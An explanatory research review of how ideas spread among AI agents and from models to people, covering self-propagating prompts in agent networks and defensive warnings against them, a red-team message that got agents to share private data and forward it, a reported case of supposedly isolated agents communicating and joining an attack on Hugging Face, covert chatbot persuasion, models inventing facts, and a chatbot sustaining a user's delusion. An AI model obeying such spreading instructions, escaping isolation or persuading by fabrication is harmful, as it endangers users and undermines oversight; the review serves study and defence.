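The most effective defence was a paragraph in the standing instructions. It warned agents that some others carried ideas designed to spread themselves, and instructed them to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. With this warning, the ideas that included a request for action stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested more than 150 variations over 15 generations of selection against Haiku agents given the warning. None spread beyond the first new agent. The best version of the cryptocurrency idea convinced that agent about 5% of the time.

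Warned agents also often persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its instructions. The warning could therefore spread from agent to agent and compete with the idea it described.

An operator might not need to warn every agent. In the chain, about half of the meetings with a later carrier led to adoption. At that rate, a carrier that meets six other agents produces three new carriers on average. Warning just over two-thirds of the agents would bring that average below one, even if the warned agents never talked a carrier out of the idea.

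The warning works because the ideas stayed in the chain only when they included an explicit request to pass them on. The selection method also favoured explicit requests, so it may have missed subtler ideas. The hidden preferences that Weckbecker and colleagues passed between agents, for example, contain no request that an agent could recognise. The experiments also did not measure whether, or how often, warned agents refuse to forward messages they have good reason to pass on, such as a notice about a security flaw.

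### Social networks for agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to test whether an idea could spread through public posts. They first let six agents fill it with ordinary posts. A new agent then read the site, where the latest post contained the idea. If the agent adopted the idea, software erased its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let it post again. If the new post repeated the idea, the researchers tested that post next.

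Even after extensive selection, no idea spread through posts alone to a second agent, including when its request was harmless. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. Agents that did adopt an idea mixed it with the site's philosophical discussions in their own posts, so those posts no longer convinced anyone. The researchers had some success with Gemini 3 Flash only when a conventional malicious program did the copying by directly replacing the agent's instructions.

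Spreading the idea was easier in the imitation than on Moltbook in one way, because every new agent was sure to see it. But it may have been harder in another, because returning agents often recognised the same few names, which could have made posting again seem pointless.

Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. About 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, seemed to be attempts to start a self-propagating idea. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with those 2,000.

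A few accounts had written most of the posts in nearly all of the several groups that first looked like successful spread. The most prominent attempt invited agents to post in a particular community and to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posting on a regular schedule produced most of the activity. Some other agents responded, but everyone else stopped soon after those seven accounts did, so the idea probably spread only one step.

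The closest thing to an exception was Crustafarianism, a religion for agents with its own website. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. People had also shared the religion widely online, and some agents may have posted about it because their owners told them to. The search could have missed ideas that agents reworded completely or passed on in private, so it shows only that no obvious case was very successful.

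Other research helps explain why. Studies summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day, but they replied to one another much less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the activity mostly imitates social media, without sustained conversation. In terms of the growth condition, each agent may have had many contacts but only a tiny chance of convincing any one of them.

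What drew attention did not necessarily spread either. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts. Negative posts received many more replies than others, but the replies were usually neutral, and there was little sign that negativity spread from one day to the next.

### Would larger networks select stronger ideas?

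With more agents, each idea would be copied more often, giving accidental changes more chances to produce an effective version. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on a small scale by running the four ideas that included a call to action through 20 steps without deliberately altering them. Two accumulated changes, while the other two mostly survived in their original wording. Some surviving versions of each changed idea convinced more agents than the original had. A few versions of the cryptocurrency idea also gained a passage encouraging agents to change it further, which could speed up its evolution.

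These gains are uncertain. The researchers tested each surviving version in 50 meetings, so a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The best-scoring of several versions will also often look better than it is. Between steps, the researchers deleted every file except the standing instructions, so the ideas could carry over only through those instructions, their most effective route.

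Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives stronger reason for concern. On a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, one message asking agents to share private data and forward the request reached all six agents in a test group. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. Like the chain experiments, this was a deliberate test, but the agents had weeks of history and represented real users. The test ran within a single period of activity, so it does not show that the message would have survived a loss of context. The researchers also saw a small fraction of agents adopt habits that limited such attacks.

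Microsoft contrasts this with an earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious messages. In the larger network, even GPT-5 struggled to resist them. This suggests that small tests can understate the risk, but the models and attacks also differed, so network size may not be the cause.

Selection can build up improvements to an idea only if agents copy it accurately, and in these experiments accuracy usually depended on an explicit demand for exact copying. A warned agent can easily recognise such a demand, and software can easily find repeated text. Ideas that agents retell freely are harder to detect but tend to lose their content. The main uncertainty is whether some ideas can avoid this trade-off, as many human proverbs do, by being both easy to remember accurately and worth repeating without a request.

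Self-propagating ideas are also seldom the easiest attack today. On a social network, an attacker can post the same message from many accounts. In a team of coding agents that share one computer, controlling a single agent may be enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect the danger to grow when companies use many specialised agents, because an attacker might be able to reach the agent with important permissions only through several others. An established idea would also be hard to remove, because an operator would have to clear it from most of the agents at once, or the remaining carriers could convince the others again.

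The essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that, in the longer run, the ideas that spread are more likely to persuade people to spend money and effort spreading them among AI systems than to destroy their human carriers. No experiment described here tested this, because none included people who could provide those resources.

Goals can also pass between agents without a message designed to spread. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an agent with a harmful goal can leave it in memory for a later, well-behaved agent to carry out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to share messages in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A warning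 about chain letters might not have helped in either case, since agents could act on what they read without being asked to pass it on.

### Testing what a model spreads

Developers usually test how a model answers a user, which reveals little about what its copies will repeat to one another. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* suggests checking before release whether a model tends to spread harmful values, for example by asking it to find situations in which its copies would do so. The paper also suggests examining agents' long-term memory for signs that such values are spreading, and training models to be honest, which might make them less likely to spread harmful values covertly.

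A direct test would put copies of a model in several realistic settings, such as a coding team, a business and a discussion forum. Testers would give one agent an idea and record which other agents adopted it, what they did as a result and how the idea changed. They would also need comparison groups without the planted idea, and long chains of agents whose contexts are erased, to see whether the idea lasts.

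The test should include true and useful ideas alongside false and harmful ones, so that a model cannot do well by never passing anything on. Testers should also report how many variations they tried, because a model that resists the first ten may still accept the thousandth.

The most useful result for each idea would be the chance that an agent adopts it at each step. An operator could multiply that chance by the number of agents each of its agents usually meets to see whether the idea would grow in its network. The same model might be safe in a team of three and unsafe in a company with hundreds of connected agents.

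## How models' ideas reach people

Models can influence people by discussing disputed subjects with them, by making suggestions as they write, and by using some words so often that people pick them up. Researchers have measured the effects of conversation on opinion most thoroughly. But few people choose to debate politics with a chatbot, whereas suggestions and repeated words reach people who are busy with something else.

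### Arguing with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on argument, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

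The average persuasive conversation with a model moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Giving the model information about the participant made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive, though many people have worried that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, although Hackenburg and colleagues did find one.

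Models told to present facts and evidence shifted listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told simply to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, about twice the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

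The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that a model pushed for more facts "runs out of accurate facts" and starts to invent them. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

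Rand also worked on a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to 404 Media, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles found shifts of up to 10 points. Rand suggests that Americans had already heard most of the arguments.

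About a third of the effect in the voter study remained after a month, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Although the chatbots had instructions to stay factual, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand's explanation is that the web, and therefore the training text, contains more inaccurate claims from the right.

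The same method can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such conversations lowered belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). But other experiments have used models to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so conversation does not inherently favour the truth. If Rand is right about why models invent facts, a model should at least need to invent fewer when it argues for a well-supported position.

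### Why debaters lose to models

If facts persuade, a model has an advantage because it can write many of them quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

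| Who tried to persuade | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

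Limiting the model to the debaters' pace and length had a clearer effect, eliminating its advantage. Without the limit, the model wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The debaters might also do better in person than in these text chats.

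Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with a model raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did, so the models seem to have got signatures mostly by moving supporters to act. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss this effect.

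### Persuasion that has to wait for an opening

All these participants were in paid studies that arranged a persuasive conversation for them. In ordinary use, the subject may not come up, and a chatbot that pushes a view anyway risks exposure. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed immediately.

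Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach with a chatbot they built, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

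Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the participants in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among participants who received a covert argument because of the secret instructions. Those arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

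The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. If 40% of the open effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, the remaining effect would be about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would probably notice. Elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, so a company would have few chances to persuade most users. But the covert experiment covered only one issue and did not use a model trained to persuade, so it does not show how much a determined company could influence users.

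### Suggestions that writers do not use

An autocomplete tool can suggest an opinion whenever someone starts a sentence, even if they haven't started a political conversation. For *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. The two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, had 2,582 participants.

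In a survey after the task, participants' own opinions had moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, similar in size to the effect of the persuasive conversations, though the questions and methods differ.

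Opinions shifted even among participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Differences in who rejected the text are unlikely to explain this alone, because people who reject every suggestion probably include many who disagree with the text, which should make a shift harder to find. These participants had still read the suggestions, which may have been enough to change their opinions.

Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased or that their own views had changed. The researchers also tested a warning and a debriefing, both modelled on messages in real AI products. Neither significantly reduced the shift in participants' views, according to the study, as quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

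*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how a model's suggestions influence writers, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started reading suggestions before they had worked out what they thought. They then spent much of their effort judging and developing the suggested ideas instead of finding their own. Because they could edit everything, they felt fully in control. A general warning to be careful about accepting suggestions does little, which may be because the suggestions may already have determined which arguments writers are considering.

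People also adopt whole passages willingly. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited a model's version until they were satisfied. They preferred the model's version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. They had already written their own paragraph, so saving effort cannot easily explain the choice.

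### From "delve" in ChatGPT to "delve" in podcasts

A person who reads a lot of text by one model may start to use its favourite words. This is hard to detect in the person's writing, because the model may have written it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore looked at speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). A later version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, which they chose with software that separates spontaneous conversation from scripted speech.

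To identify the words ChatGPT uses more than people do, researchers had GPT models edit texts written by people and compared how often each word appeared before and after. They scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its odds of appearing after editing to its odds before. For example, if a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, and its score is the logarithm of 11. "Delve" scored highest, and "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" were also near the top.

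They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not existed. To do this, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, so that their combined use matched the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this combination predicted. It was about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, and slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common than predicted, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

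The timing supports a link to ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the same words showed no average increase. But they could not tell from the podcasts which speakers had used ChatGPT. A speaker could have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from a scientific abstract that a chatbot had edited, or from another guest. All three would be influence from the model, but only the first is direct. The method also cannot rule out that some other change in late 2022 made the same words more common.

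An experiment with 496 people showed that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough to influence their word choice. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers randomly assigned the word each person saw, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, though the test lasted only one session.

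People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but ChatGPT is unusual because it is a single source with fixed habits that talks to so many people. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the predicted level, by 35% in a sample covering all kinds of podcasts. By then people had begun to treat the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models also used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed above the predicted level.

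None of this shows that opinions spread in the same way. "Mug" and "cup" mean the same thing, but saying that Russia "annexed" Crimea implies a different political position from saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia. People who care about the difference might notice the wording and resist it, while others might copy it as easily as "mug". The podcast study did not test either possibility.

### Spiral personas

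In one reported case, people post model-written text that asks others to prompt their own models in the same way. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who said they had "awakened" a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They posted long texts by the chatbot about consciousness, recursion and spirals, so Lopez calls these personalities spiral personas. Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", files that let a particular persona reappear in a new conversation or another model.

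These posts are well documented. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on a newer model, ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona with a similar tone. Lopez reports no comparison with other prompts, so any mystical prompt about awakening might do the same.

Lopez found almost no cases of the full pattern before January 2025, a sharp rise at the start of April and a decline from August. Lopez attributes the rise mainly to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March and the decline to OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of the model in August. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing. A few widely shared posts could also have started the rise.

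How the personas spread is less certain. Lopez compares them to parasites that use people to reproduce, but stresses that this need not involve any intention. He thinks the models most likely fell into a self-perpetuating pattern by accident. One reader objected that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour better. Someone who thinks a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Another reader replied that the claims most likely to spread will appear whether or not they are true. The two views are compatible, since a claim to be conscious may spread because some people believe it and want to help.

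Much of the similarity between personas may have arisen without copying. Lopez describes users who were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were private, and takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently in most cases. If so, spirals and consciousness are an attractor for these models in certain long conversations. Agents in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues used similar language about resonance and consciousness. The decline after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o also suggests that the model kept producing new cases. If seeds alone had sustained the spread, withdrawing one model should have had less effect, unless the seeds worked poorly on other models.

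Lopez's method cannot show how common the pattern is. Lopez looked for signs of it in hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, which would miss people who never posted and those who tried a seed and lost interest. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these are more common in the affected users than in other people who post about such subjects. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at about 190 million, so even 2,000 cases would be about one user in 95,000. The true number could be much higher or lower.

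*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes the conversations themselves, which public posts usually lack. In one, a user cited articles and acquaintances' views as evidence against a chatbot's claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This shows that a model can actively maintain such a belief. But these cases also come from people with serious problems, so they do not show how often ordinary conversations go this way.

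Researchers could measure the spread by taking a random sample of people who see a seed and recording how many try it, how many get a persona, and how many then post a seed of their own. Together with the number of people who see each seed, these rates would show whether seeds alone can sustain the pattern.

### Which influences return to the web

Most of these effects can end with the person affected. Someone whose view of a tax changes by ten points may never write about it, and more than half of the change may be gone in a month. The petition results suggest that arguments might spread further by moving people to act on views they already hold, since those people may also start to post about them. But the experiment counted signatures and donations, not what participants later said in public.

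Writing assistants are more likely to create a loop because they influence text directly. If the writer publishes that text, the assistant's slant reaches other readers, and possibly the training data of later models, even if the writer's own opinion soon reverts. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked with a biased AI became more biased. When the AI's judgement of a set of faces differed from theirs, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.

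A feedback loop between models and what people write can strengthen a bias without making it grow forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leans 10 points to one side, which shifts what people publish by 3 points, and their text then shifts the next model by 1.5 points. If the original cause of the lean remains, the next model leans 11.5 points, and later ones settle at about 11.8. The lean would grow without limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before.

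Spiral personas have the most direct loop back into models, since their seeds include requests to be repeated and many of the longer texts are explicitly meant for future training data. They are also easy to recognise, so a developer can filter them out or change the model that produces them. Something similar happened to "delve" once people associated it with AI. A slant that enters public writing through autocomplete is harder to stop, because most of the people who absorbed it in the experiments were unaware of it.

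## When models train on text written by models

Models write a growing share of the web text that developers use for training. A model drafts a page, and a person or company decides whether to publish it. Search engines and social platforms then affect how many people see it. Developers later collect some of the published pages, filter them and train a new model on what remains, and that model helps write the next round of pages. An idea can become more or less common at each step, so its spread depends on publishers and filters as well as on the models.

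### How much of the web models write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Software that detects AI writing misses some of it and flags some human writing, so they corrected for these errors, partly by checking how often the software flagged pages from before ChatGPT.

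| Kind of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will collect less AI text than one who takes everything. These are shares of web pages, and the share in a given training set could be higher or lower.

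The often-quoted figure of about a third has two sources, which measure different things. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that models had written or helped to write 35% of English-language websites newly published by mid-2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 35% in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but for pages in a July 2026 snapshot that carried a date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read, according to Pew Research Center's notes on the method, and those pages may not be typical.

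Bestvater and colleagues put the share at only 10% for all English pages, old and new, which is less than a third of the figure that Visokay and colleagues give for the following month. Both samples were large, so chance cannot explain the gap. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector, but Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI pages that the detector missed. They also gave the detector all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues used only the main text and left out very short pages. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. The safest conclusion is that models wrote or helped write somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages, and a larger share of recent ones.

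Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles as the AI share rose from month to month, but they had only 33 monthly samples and could have missed small changes. The difference in tone may come partly from who uses AI, since a company's marketing pages would be positive whether a person or an AI wrote them.

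Search engines can make AI text more visible than its share of the web suggests. For *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), researchers searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 how-to articles. Models had written most of the text on about 10% of the sites in the results, compared with about 4% of randomly chosen sites. The AI-written sites did not rank significantly lower than the others. How-to topics may attract more AI-written blogs than other topics, so the difference does not prove that Bing favours such text.

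### Why rare words disappear first

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original text and produce less varied writing, a problem called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding model output to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it.

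Part of the later disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of the term and questions whether the conditions in many experiments resemble real training. It also considers the argument that careless use of models could flood the internet with poor text and hold back later progress.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, explains the basic process with a much simpler kind of model. An n-gram model predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. In the simplest case it ignores context and just draws words at random, in proportion to how common they were. If a word's share of the text is p and the model writes M tokens (here, words), the chance that the word never appears is

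(1 − p)^M

A word that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the text has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 words. In the other 63% of cases it appears 1.6 times on average, so its expected share stays the same. But if the next model learns only from the new batch, a missing word can never return. The same process happens to genes in small populations, where biologists call it drift.

Riis ran this loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicted each word from the previous two. When the model replaced the whole text each time, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary and 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences were left after 12 generations. Sequences disappear faster because all three words have to survive and appear together again. When the model replaced a quarter of the text each time, 83% to 86% of the vocabulary survived.

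Drift also removes errors. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, many of them disappeared along with rare but correct words. The loop therefore shifts text toward its most common forms, whether or not they are the best.

The same arithmetic shows why accumulation helps. A batch of M tokens gives a word's share a random error with a variance of p(1 − p)/M. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the variance is about ten times as large. If the old text stays and each new batch is as long as the original, the first new batch is half of the total, the second is a third, and so on. Each error then counts for less than the one before, and the total variance can never exceed

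(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) × p(1 − p)/M ≈ 0.64 × p(1 − p)/M

The random error stays smaller than that of a single batch under replacement, no matter how many generations pass. The original text also still contains every rare word.

### What publishers keep

Riis also considers what happens when people choose which of the model's outputs to publish, instead of publishing them all. Suppose the public record contains only two sentences, "Anna lost Anna's key" and "Ben lost Ben's key", in equal numbers. A model that predicts each word from only the previous one learns that "Anna's" follows "lost" half the time and "Ben's" follows it the other half. It will therefore write "Anna lost Ben's key" as often as "Anna lost Anna's key".

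If people publish all of this text, the four possible sentences become equally common. A later model can't learn the link between the first name and the second, even with a longer memory, because the record no longer contains it. If an editor publishes only the sentences in which the names match, discarding half the drafts, the link survives even though the memory of the model that wrote them was too short to capture it.

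Riis proves a general version of this. When models publish text in the same proportions in which they generate it, a stable record contains only structure that their short memory can reproduce, and looking further ahead brings no benefit. The stable record can keep longer-range structure if publication rewards a quality that requires it. The proof of this second result covers rules that make better text more likely to appear, but not every strict pass-or-fail rule like the editor's.

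Whether selection helps therefore depends on what people reward. A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, so selecting programs that pass can preserve something valuable. Political essays have no such test, and Riis notes that selection may simply reinforce what editors and readers already prefer. Even good selection can remove useful text. For example, a model trained only on finished proofs learns what a proof looks like, but little about how to recover from a failed attempt.

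Two parts of Riis's argument about n-gram models also apply to large language models, though Riis does not claim that the two kinds of model behave alike. Any finite sample can miss something rare, and the usual training penalty pushes any learner towards the word frequencies in the public record. But large models can use thousands of words of context, so they do not lose the link between two names in a short sentence. They also give some probability to words they have not seen recently, so a loss need not be permanent.

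Scale matters even more, because in a batch of 10 trillion tokens, the 37% chance of disappearing applies to a phrase expected to appear only once. Chance could remove a fact that one web page mentions, but not a political opinion that 5% of writers hold. If an opinion that common fades from models' output, the cause must be something other than chance.

Real text written by people and models together does not yet show the losses seen in closed loops. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* examined millions of scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2025. After 2023, words associated with models became much more common, but vocabulary grew slightly faster than before, and the list of the most common words changed more from year to year. Scientists choose the topics and edit the text, and new research brings new terms, so these abstracts are very different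 from the output of models trained only on one another's text.

### Ten generations of self-training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, and that copy wrote the next set. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, as in the iterated learning experiments with people. Each run lasted ten generations, and each condition had five runs.

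The researchers mainly measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another raise the score if both put the giver, gift and receiver in the same order. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which passages to pass on. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2.

| Passages passed on | Score at the start | Score after ten generations |
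|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The best 70%, as scored by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from research on human languages. Each new learner makes a language more regular, which at first makes it more systematic. But unless the language also has to be useful for communication, it keeps getting simpler until it loses necessary distinctions.

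The early rise could instead have come from the models just cleaning up messy web text. To test this, the researchers started another set of runs from artificial text that was already highly regular. The score rose slightly from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The small rise is only modest evidence against the clean-up explanation. The final score is more informative, because two very different starting texts led to almost the same score, as they would if the models were returning to their own default.

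The filter scored passages by whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were consistent and whether a summary could preserve their meaning. Random selection made almost no difference, so the benefit came from what the filter selected. "Sustained" is a slightly misleading word, because the filter made the text more systematic than both the starting text and ordinary human writing. The final score was 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the starting text and 0.43 for human writing.

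Other changes happened in an order similar to Riis's. After ten unfiltered generations, the rarest quarter of sentence types had kept 32% of its original variety, and the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other forms that depend on the speaker's purpose disappeared earlier than plain statements. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with uncommon ones. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. The quality filter slowed this change but did not stop it.

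These experiments are good evidence that the choice of text matters more than the amount, at least for models of this size and a loop with no fresh human text. They provide little evidence about opinions, because the researchers measured how the models wrote and not what they claimed. The quality filter would probably accept a clear, consistent argument for a false claim as readily as one for a true claim. It could therefore keep the text grammatical while one side of a political debate disappeared from it.

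### When a slant grows

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) study a chain of learners whose hypotheses can be of any kind, including opinions. Each learner starts with the same prior and sees examples from the previous learner. After a task rules out hypotheses that do not work, the learner picks the most probable one left and writes examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on a single hypothesis that the prior favours and the task allows.

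Suppose two opinions both pass the task and have prior probabilities of 51% and 49%. Learners that sample their beliefs would keep both at about those levels. Learners that always pick the more probable opinion can end up with only the first, despite the small difference. To counter this, Ren and colleagues suggest ending the process early or adding examples of the opinion that is disappearing. The outcome also depends on how clear the examples are, as in the story of the old woman's bag.

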